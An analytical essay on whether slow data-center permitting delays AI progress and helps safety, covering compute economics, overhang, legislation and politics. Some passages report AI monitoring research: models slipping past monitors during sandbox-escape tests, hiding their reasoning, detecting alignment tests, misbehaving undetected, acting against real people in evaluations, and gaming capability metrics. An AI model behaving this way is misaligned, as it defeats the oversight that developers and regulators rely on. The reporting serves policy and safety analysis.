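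By contrast, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, predict that slower building would hold back the training of new models and turn companies toward applications. They see the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off spending less on training but neither dares to cut back alone. Slower growth in the supply of data centers would make training more expensive and make a rival's spending less likely to buy a lead that wins over customers. Both companies could then spend less on training and put their compute into inference, "which is where the revenue is in any case."

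They also think that existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business uses. Their evidence is that Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, Fable 5, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom they quote, adds that the backlash might keep AI companies from building too much. If the industry can support 100 new data centers and plans 1,000, communities that refuse the other 900 are helping investors.

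The claim that scarcity makes companies race less is the argument's weak point. A shortage raises the cost of inference as well as training, so it doesn't by itself favor one over the other. It eases the prisoner's dilemma between rivals only if it holds them all back together, and legal friction slows some companies more than others. A company whose competitor is stuck in a pipeline dispute has more reason to train a bigger model, since the competitor can't quickly match it. Anthropic's long-term commitments look like an attempt to secure supply before others do. A company that gives up on a giant training run may also use the chips for experiments, which customers would not notice.

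OpenAI shifted toward inference in 2025, while construction was booming, so a further shift in 2027 would not show that MacCarthy and Klaus were right. They are also unsure that inference is a good business. Companies are moving work to cheaper models, and Goldman Sachs has barred employees other than engineers from using advanced AI tools. If they are still right about the race, friction would slow frontier development more than everyday use, which is what people who welcome the delay for safety reasons would want.

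### If the public gets less

If Masley is right that use slows while development continues, the clearest benefit would be a more gradual change in work. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at once. A tenth fewer chips would mean 3 to 17 million fewer agents, some of which would have done work that people now do. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of an economic transition rise with its speed, as some economists argue happened when American manufacturing towns faced competition from Chinese imports. Regulators, courts and legislatures also adjust slowly. Workers who have three years instead of two to change occupation may be better off even if the best model in a laboratory is just as strong as it would have been without the delay.

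This benefit could be small, because chips may not limit adoption. MacCarthy and Klaus cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect businesses to take decades to reorganize around AI. They also cite a Bank of England estimate that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024. If adoption depends mainly on reorganization, losing some chips has little effect on it. But the excess demand for tokens in 2026 suggests that compute was limiting at least the heaviest users, who are mostly programmers. Rationing would push some of them to smaller open models, billions of copies of which could run on the same memory.

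If friction slows the use of AI more than its development, the drawback would be a wider gap between the systems companies have and those everyone else sees. A company can let a few thousand employees use its largest model all day with a small part of its compute, but it might not have enough chips to offer the same model to millions of customers. It would then have reason to keep its best system for research and sell a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a fast acceleration even a modest technical lead could become a large difference in power, and ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the American government with abilities vastly superior to anybody else's. Such a lead would be harder for outsiders to see if friction limited public access.

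Slowing the use of AI more than its development would also give people less warning. Voters and officials learn what AI can do largely by using it or seeing it affect their work. If the strongest systems stay inside a few companies, a legislator who tries a rationed chatbot may reasonably conclude that there is no hurry. Lawmakers would then face little pressure to use the extra year, whereas widespread, visible use of capable agents might have led to laws sooner, though perhaps worse ones.

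Competition and open models limit the gap. Companies need revenue and would lose sales if they held back a model while rivals were willing to sell similar ones, so they should release most systems fairly soon. Open models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, were only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But that lag is measured against released models, so it doesn't account for any that companies keep to themselves.

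## Would the time gained be used to make AI safer?

A delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that the work of preventing risks can keep up, and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain." He meant a slowdown chosen by companies and governments. When a zoning vote or a pipeline dispute causes the delay, nobody has planned how to use the time. Any safety benefit then comes from people who already work on AI safety and regulation, and it is large only if their work is limited mainly by time.

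### What safety work needs

Alignment researchers need strong models to study, because some failures don't appear in weaker ones. In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to a model built for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways the company's usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Another six months would have given researchers more time to fix these failures only if it came after the model was built, because a delay before then would not have exposed them.

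Until alignment research succeeds, developers have to monitor their models as they work. Usually a second AI system reviews the model's actions and the reasoning it writes out while planning them, and tries to stop the model before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

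Researchers would have plenty to do with more time. UK AISI writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, that "alignment is not solved." The institute found that newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what the reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed test environments), the models more often slipped past a monitor that saw only their actions. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, so its good behavior there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

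Safety measures also need chips. OpenAI's monitoring system runs detectors on every token that a monitored model produces and passes anything suspicious to larger AI investigators. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A company with 100 chips that monitored all its work this way would have about 83 for the work itself and 17 for monitoring. After losing 10 chips, it would have 75 for the work if it kept monitoring, but 90 if it stopped, which is more than before the loss. A chip shortage therefore gives a company a reason to cut monitoring, although an undetected failure could harm it much more than the extra chips would help.

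Sam Bowman of Anthropic argued in his 2024 essay *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, which it could lose if it failed to find enough compute. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion. Still, slow permitting does give researchers more months, with fewer chips in each. If losing a tenth of its chips stretches a company's takeoff from 17 months to about 20, as under Chan and colleagues' numbers, its safety researchers have 18% more time. But if they kept the same share of the chips, their total computation would rise by only 6%, because 20 months with nine-tenths of the chips equals 18 months with all of them. Work that depends mainly on thinking and writing would gain the most, and large experiments would gain little.

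Laws and standards take a long time to develop but need almost no compute. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, discusses choices the state was still making about how to carry out the law. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute plans to work out better practices with the companies, and these could later inform formal standards. A few more months might help this work a good deal, while more chips would hardly speed it up.

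### Time before takeoff and time during it

A month gained during takeoff is probably worth more than a month gained before it. The systems researchers most need to study exist by then, and AI can do part of the safety research. Each month also carries more risk. If the step from an automated coder to superintelligence takes 16 months, as in Kokotajlo's spring forecast, an extra month during that step makes it about 6% longer, while an extra month beforehand only postpones it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar case for slowing down now, during what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey."

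Some of this value depends on whether people can trust safety research done by AI systems, and weaker monitoring makes it harder to trust. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with such help. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. On his view, the weeks or months that friction might add are a small part of the time researchers need, no matter when they come.

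But time before takeoff is useful too. Bowman expected most of Anthropic's safety work to happen before transformative AI arrives, which is roughly when takeoff begins. Governments also have to start early on measures that take a long time, such as hiring inspectors or passing a law that gives them access to companies, for these to be in place before takeoff ends.

Slow permitting mostly adds time before takeoff, because a steady loss of compute delays takeoff more reliably than it lengthens it. The value of that time therefore depends heavily on whether governments and companies are preparing during the delay.

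### What officials study during the pauses

The officials who impose the pauses are using them to plan for data centers, not to make AI safer. New York is spending its year-long pause on rules about electricity bills, the environment and the grid. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) reports that many local officials have said they will use their moratoriums to collect information and draw up guidelines for data center development.

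Jackson and Bernard collected 17 guides for these study periods from governments, researchers and advocacy groups. Four concern zoning or model ordinances, and three concern community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises a town something in return for its support. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, published one of the guides in May 2026. It lists questions to ask developers before going ahead and signs that a project may be an undisclosed data center, such as a very large parcel of land, high demand for water and power, or a vague name like "technology park."

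These are sensible things for a county to study, and a county planning office is poorly placed to study whether a model deceives its developers. The study periods are therefore unlikely to produce rules about AI behavior. When New York's pause ends, the state may have better electricity rates for large customers and stricter limits on diesel generators, but its officials will know no more than before about the AI models running in the data centers.

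Turner Lee and West of Brookings object to moratoriums on related grounds in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, where they discuss the need to hold companies accountable. A moratorium doesn't require a company to test a model, report a failure or let an inspector in. That is a good reason not to count a moratorium as AI safety policy, but less of a reason to oppose one, because a legislature can pause construction and regulate models in the same session.

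### Elections, bills and research carry on

Defenders of the delay can reply that people other than the officials who cause it can use the time. Alignment researchers and legislators keep working while a county argues about a data center's noise. If slow permitting pushes the most dangerous systems back by two months, everyone working on safety gets two more months, whether or not anyone intended it.

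Congress made some progress on AI during 2026, but none of the three major proposals counted in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) had become law as of December 4. In June Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December Trahan had revised her bill, the FRONTIER Act, to let stronger state laws survive, but it still set no binding federal safety standards. On November 19 three House members released an outline for an AI safety bill, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

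The proposal most relevant to the pace of AI is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, which would be very fast, they would start in mid-2028, about when Kokotajlo expects an automated coder. A difference of a few months could then determine whether the evaluators are in place before the systems they are supposed to examine are built.

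A short delay has a small chance of making this difference. If the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in any month of a four-year period, and the evaluators start work on a fixed date within it, a six-week delay has about a 3% chance of moving the coder's arrival from before that date to after it. Six weeks is the upper end of the rough estimate for outright refusals. A six-month delay would have about a 12% chance. The same arithmetic applies to the next president's inauguration in January 2029.

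Delay also gives people who want weaker laws more time. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticizes a draft that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers and that leaked in October. He thinks it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. In his view the policy window "feels wide open," and passing a weak bill could close it. More months of negotiation could lead to a better law or a worse one. The case for delay here assumes that politicians will take the risks more seriously as they see more of what AI can do, which seems likely after the incidents of 2026 but is hardly certain.

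### Comparison with deliberate limits

A deliberate limit on AI can respond to danger, apply to the most advanced developers, end when a company meets a safety condition, and give someone the job of using the time. For example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. It also held back its largest planned run until smaller ones could provide more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

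On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The table compares slow permitting with these measures and the SAFE AI Act.

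| | Slow permitting | OpenAI's August pause | Altman and Brockman's limits | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to danger from models | No | Yes | Yes, through a measure of capability | Yes, through government evaluations |
| Applies to leading developers | Unevenly | OpenAI only | Those that agree | Those under American law |
| Ends on a safety condition | No | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgment | Yes, but with no named judge | Probably, in a regulator's judgment |
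| Gives someone the job of using the time | Only for local concerns | OpenAI's safety and security teams | Not yet | Evaluators inside companies |

Permits depend on a building's location, emissions and demand for power. A 300-megawatt campus faces the same objections whether it will train a dangerous AI model or store photographs. A limit on capability follows danger more closely, but it needs a good measure of capability. OpenAI favors perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it.

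Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he thinks perplexity is an inadequate basis for a limit because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which account for much of what makes models capable. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

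Friction has the same weakness to a greater degree, because a company that can't add chips has a strong reason to develop better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute appears to explain a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

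Slow permitting also leaves each company to decide what to cut when it has less compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that a company may use to make its models more capable. In their hypothetical example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The limit would not require blocking construction or taking compute from safety research. A company that loses a campus to a permit dispute would more likely protect its capabilities research and cut the compute that serves customers. The proposal relies on companies classifying their own work honestly, so Dean and Larsen want outside auditors to check the figures. They estimate that with extra safeguards the error could be as low as about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

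A pause with a safety condition ends when people have done specified work. In August, UK AISI's test agents took sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation, and the institute halted its riskiest tests. It promised to tighten internet access, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider how it designed them. By October 1 it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). New York's pause ends by a fixed date whatever happens in AI, and OpenAI could not get a permit sooner by producing a safety result.

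The first of Altman and Brockman's limits would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. AISI's December findings suggest that companies may soon struggle to meet a strict version of that condition, which is when such a limit would be useful.

Deliberate pauses also make it easier to put safety work first. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments in August, it moved safety and alignment work before the rest. If its monitoring staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to stop the activity. A county board has no reason to respond that quickly, and can't if it takes 18 months to decide on a rezoning.

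One advantage of slow permitting is that it already exists and companies can't waive it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argue that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and say the September pause has "a real competitive cost." The companies also disagree about when to pause. Anthropic told Axios in August that its safety guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require OpenAI's pause. Both companies were delaying some releases or work, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that "neither is stopping." Voluntary limits could easily fail under competitive pressure, and the SAFE AI Act is only a draft.

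Better information about how companies use their chips would help in judging both kinds of delay. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much AI research is done by AI systems themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. If several companies did so, outsiders could check whether one that lost a data center campus to a permit fight had cut its safety work, its services to customers or its research on stronger models.

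## Could accidental delay make the transition more dangerous?

Some critics think a delay would do more harm than good, because it could make a later takeoff faster, weaken the developers they trust most or damage the politics of AI regulation. They are mostly criticizing a deliberate ban on construction and, since March 2026, usually one particular bill. Slow permitting shares some, but not all, of that bill's faults.

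### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in the Senate on March 25. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers, including projects already under way. It defines these as any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Because the definition includes the racks, the ban on upgrades would probably stop companies from putting newer chips into old buildings, which they can still do when they have ordinary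 permit problems.

The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws meeting a list of conditions and one of those laws expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government review of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centers did not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and that they used union labor and had the consent of nearby communities.

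The bill would also ban the export of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* notes that no country has such laws, so the bill would for now ban all AI chip exports.

In March, the Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS News, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterms. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill. The group included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could still veto it.

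### Would progress jump when the delay ended?

The most common safety objection to any pause is that it creates a compute overhang, so that capability jumps when the pause ends. In *Cruxes for overhang*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman concluded that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. The limit has to end suddenly or companies have to find a way around it, and companies have to be able to catch up with where they would otherwise have been. If a company stops for two years and then continues at its old pace, everything arrives two years late and there is no jump.

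Stein-Perlman expects companies to catch up only partially after a delay. A training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a company that did one of 10^27 FLOP a year before, so a company can't skip steps without some loss. A company that has released nothing better for two years has also earned less, attracted less investment and probably lost some researchers. But even partial catch-up could be dangerous if it happened near the most dangerous capability levels, where he thinks time for safety work is most valuable.

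In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which something external had halted a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology had then leapt forward. He examined several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies' costs and output and from 21 case studies of technical progress.

The closest example he found was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and the record didn't improve much until 1963. Jet engines had advanced in the meantime for use in aircraft, and when someone put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years. It still did not quite return to the prewar trend, and another pause followed. Fiber-optic cables had a clearer pause and catch-up, but a hard engineering problem caused that pause, not an outside limit.

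Heninger offers some reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and the rules that replaced the halt are still stricter than those before it. Ireland also replaced its pause around Dublin with a new rule. Pauses discourage investors and students too. And if an industry buys most of an input, pausing the industry also slows the input's development. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is one of the main markets for the processors it uses.

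A reader of the AI Impacts post replied that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is partly convincing, and Heninger still considers an overhang plausible. The objection is weaker if the pause lowers demand for chips.

A ban on training would leave far more computing power unused than a shortage of buildings would. Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years while a company's computing power keeps tripling every year. When the ban ends, the company has nine times as much computing power installed and running, and two years of new methods it has never tried at full scale. It could have a much stronger model within months.

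If the government blocks construction instead, the company keeps training on the chips it has and uses better methods as it finds them. The main exceptions are methods that help only in larger runs. When construction resumes, the company still needs a year or more to put up the buildings.

A delayed company could build faster than usual to catch up. Suppose it has 10 units of compute and plans to have 30 after one year and 90 after two, but can add nothing in the first year. To get back on plan by the end of the second year, it has to add 80 units that year instead of the planned 60. That is only a third more construction, but compute would grow ninefold in a year instead of threefold. If capability keeps pace with compute, the company would make two years of progress in one.

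This would be a real overhang, but it requires chipmakers, turbine makers and builders to expand during the freeze as they would have without it. If they kept only enough capacity for the 20 units planned in the first year, they would need to produce four times that amount to create the overhang. Epoch AI expects investors to fund growth one step at a time, and such investors would be unlikely to pay for suppliers to expand without prospective buyers.

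Slow permitting is even less likely to cause a jump, because sites are approved and open at different times. The jump also can't be larger than the delay that came before it. Even if every building that counties refused at the 2026 pace opened at once, an American company would regain only the month to six weeks it had lost.

Orders that cover a whole state come closer to the dangerous case. When Texas finishes its audit, any campus that lacks only grid approval could start up immediately, with its chips already installed. New York's pause will end for every project at the same time, though developers would then compete for the same builders and equipment. Buildings finished late also open with better chips. Computation per watt is rising by about 40% a year, so a campus that opens two years late can do about twice as much computation with the same power.

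Delay can also shrink an overhang. A reader of AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 processors but could run it on about eight. On those figures, the training cluster could run more than a thousand copies as soon as training finished. If a new system could do AI research, the company could put all its copies to work as researchers, and fewer chips would mean fewer copies. Slow permitting before a takeoff therefore reduces the number of AI systems available to do research when it starts.

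### Would it help rivals catch up?

A company can use its lead to be careful. If an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and finds that its newest model deceives testers, it can spend some of those months fixing the problem and still be ahead. Permit delays use up part of the lead beforehand, whether or not anyone has found a problem.

A short delay would probably shrink the American lead over China only slightly. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months even if American companies stopped completely, so Chinese companies would advance at a third to two-thirds of their normal pace. If the same ratio holds for a short delay, setting American companies back six weeks would let Chinese companies gain two to four weeks on them. The United States also started with about five times as much AI compute as China.

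Followers learn from the leader, so slowing the leader slows them too. The first superintelligent system would arrive later, and so probably would the first Chinese one. By this argument, any slowing of the leader lengthens takeoff as long as the leader stays ahead. But the leader would lose some freedom to slow down later, when a month of delay is worth more.

A narrower American lead over China may do more harm through politics than through technology. In July, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* warned that recent Chinese progress could panic Washington, and suggested that the alarm might be unwarranted. Stein-Perlman lists a "Sputnik moment" among the events that could make a government suddenly drop its limits on training. If permit disputes made American companies appear to be falling behind, politicians might use that to justify weakening rules on the models themselves,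 even if the true gap had hardly changed.

Open models raise a separate problem, because criminals can run them without any company watching. Slow permitting in the United States could give defenders less time to prepare for a dangerous open model, though it would not make that model appear sooner. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in spring 2026 to use its Mythos model to strengthen important software before others had comparable hacking tools. If closed models arrive a month late and open ones only two weeks late, defenders lose about two weeks of their roughly four-month head start.

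Delay can also affect the balance by pushing construction abroad. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of the land and energy they used, and Purser notes in Asterisk that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Alexander Berger, who heads the funder Coefficient Giving, predicted a similar shift under Sanders's moratorium. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* quotes him as saying that developers would very likely build about the same capacity elsewhere, "just weakening US hand." American companies would still own many of the chips in those data centers, so their lead might survive, but American regulators would find it harder to inspect the sites.

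The bill tries to prevent this by banning chip exports, which a county zoning board cannot do. But Purser argues that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips, and that the United States should not use up its lead by pressing its labor and environmental priorities on other countries. Slow permitting does not use up that leverage.

Permit disputes can also change which American company leads. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities or to keep the most responsible developers in front. People who hold the second view would welcome a pipeline dispute that delayed a reckless company's campus but not one that delayed the most careful company's, and nobody chooses which company a dispute delays. A national ban would at least apply to every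 company in the country, although it would favor those that already had the most chips.

### Would researchers switch to methods that are harder to control?

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which learn mainly from text that people wrote and often reason in words that people can read. Some people doubt that such models can ever match human experts at everything. One participant in the online argument about Sanders's moratorium pointed out that if the doubters are right, the industry's enthusiasm for these models is useful, because companies are devoting enormous sums and most of a generation's research talent to an approach that won't get there. If limits on compute made that approach less attractive, companies might look for a better one now, while they still have the money and the people. The new approach might also be harder to align, perhaps because its reasoning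 would be harder to read.

The same participant still supported obstructing data centers, and thought that deliberately letting the industry waste its money was too clever a strategy to trust. He also noted that interest in language models has drawn money and people into AI of every kind, so a ban might instead drive them away from the whole field.

Others replied that almost any rival method would also need chips, both for the experiments to find it and for scaling it up if it works. Well-funded companies are already looking for alternatives, and so far they have found the Transformer hard to beat. Stein-Perlman is similarly skeptical that a company barred from larger training runs would make much faster progress on methods. He asks why its staff hadn't already found better methods if they could do so that easily.

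China is the closest real test of whether a chip shortage pushes companies toward a different approach to AI, because American export controls have limited its access to advanced chips for several years. Chinese companies have responded mostly by getting more out of each chip, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, still build large language models. The shortage there has been much more severe than any that permits are likely to cause in the United States. A company that loses a tenth of its new chips has little reason to abandon an approach that is earning billions of dollars.

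Scarcity could still cause smaller changes that matter for safety. Every word a model writes while reasoning takes computation, so a company short of chips has a reason to train its models to write less. Monitors would then have less to read, and UK AISI already finds them falling behind. But smaller models generally need to write out more of their steps, so a company without enough chips for a larger model may rely on longer written reasoning instead. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Both could result from either a law or slow county permitting, though a national ban would make them much larger.

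### Would it damage the politics of AI safety?

The LessWrong critic who doubted that a moratorium would gain more than a few months was more worried about its politics. People often oppose data centers because of their water and energy use, and the critic thinks many of those arguments are weak. The critic expects voters to see a ban on building data centers as part of the same cause, whatever Sanders meant by it. Opponents could then dismiss any later rule on AI as left-wing environmentalism. The critic cites the technology industry's turn to the right in 2024, which was a reaction to progressive policies and still influences how Washington treats AI. Safety advocates have limited influence, and the critic would rather they used it to warn legislators about AI-designed biological weapons and to promote a verified international treaty against superintelligence.

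Purser thinks the bill could make AI safety a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties, but could also push Republicans to think harder about safety. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, worries that safety is "a very junior partner" in the coalition, behind environmental and labor groups with larger lobbies. Sanders spoke at length about human extinction when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" too, but in June her examples of harm were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. If the sponsors had to bargain, they might keep the conditions on electricity and drop the one on reviewing AI products before release.

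Some on the left also object. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls the moratorium a "massive strategic blunder for the Left" and argues that it would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to prevent. A halt would make existing data centers more valuable to the companies that own them. Jacobin also published the opposite view in *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), which describes conservative farmers in Michigan and teenagers in Georgia fighting data centers, and presents them as the kind of broad working-class coalition that the left has long wanted.

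Evidence from Congress gives the critics some support. Newsweek scored every member on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that the results were mostly mixed across party lines, with a clear exception on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Sanders tied AI safety to data centers, the AI issue on which the parties in Congress differ most.

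Voters are less divided. In October half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reports that opposition had risen in every political group by July, with Democrats in the lead. Even as opposition grew across the political spectrum, attitudes became more polarized over those six months, according to *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026).

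Some Republican politicians have begun to follow their voters. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would support local moratoriums on data centers, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a moratorium after the party's losses in November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley had also opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, so at least one prominent Republican both opposes data centers and worries about AI agents getting out of control. He has few allies so far. Matt Hasan, an economist Newsweek interviewed, called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" and distinguished politicians who want accountability from those prepared to stop construction.

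The complaints that Republican politicians share with Democrats are mostly about electricity prices and tax breaks. These local grievances make the opposition bipartisan, but the critic wants to keep AI safety away from them. A reader of Asterisk defended the bill because such grievances unite people across parties, and compared it to the movement for more housing, in which libertarians and socialists cooperate without liking each other. People who join the opposition over electricity bills may hear about the larger risks from a politician who takes their own worries seriously.

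The midterms gave no evidence that linking AI safety to data center regulation loses safety advocates support. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs candidates who favor regulating both AI and data centers, won all six races in which it spent money. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though more voters cited corruption and the cost of living. One election can't rule out the backlash the critic fears, which would more likely come after a moratorium passed and people blamed it for lost jobs or a lost lead over China.

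Supporters also value a ban as a signal. In *The AI Factions*, Kate Gage, who leads the Higher Ground Institute, describes the moratorium movement as a way for populists to make a real policy framework politically thinkable, though she adds that some of them consider it the wrong fight. In the online argument, one participant thought a first ban explicitly meant to prevent dangerous AI could lead to others as legislators closed the gaps they found. Even the critic described the best outcome as a bill that makes people in Washington take a pause seriously but doesn't pass. That was roughly the situation as of early December 2026.

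Slow permitting carries little of this political risk, because a county that turns down a data center over noise doesn't tie AI safety to either party. Advocates can still create that tie by claiming such decisions as victories, as Purser says Sanders did with Denver's moratorium. Advocates could also be hurt by what other opponents of data centers do. The Center for AI Safety mentions a news report that someone shot at an Indianapolis council member's house and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" after the member had voted for a data center.

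Delay from slow permitting also lacks most of the signaling value of a deliberate restriction. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it as one of the main things safe development depends on. Congress would learn something about that ability by debating, passing and enforcing a ban for that purpose, but a zoning board's rejection of a building over its diesel generators would teach little about it.
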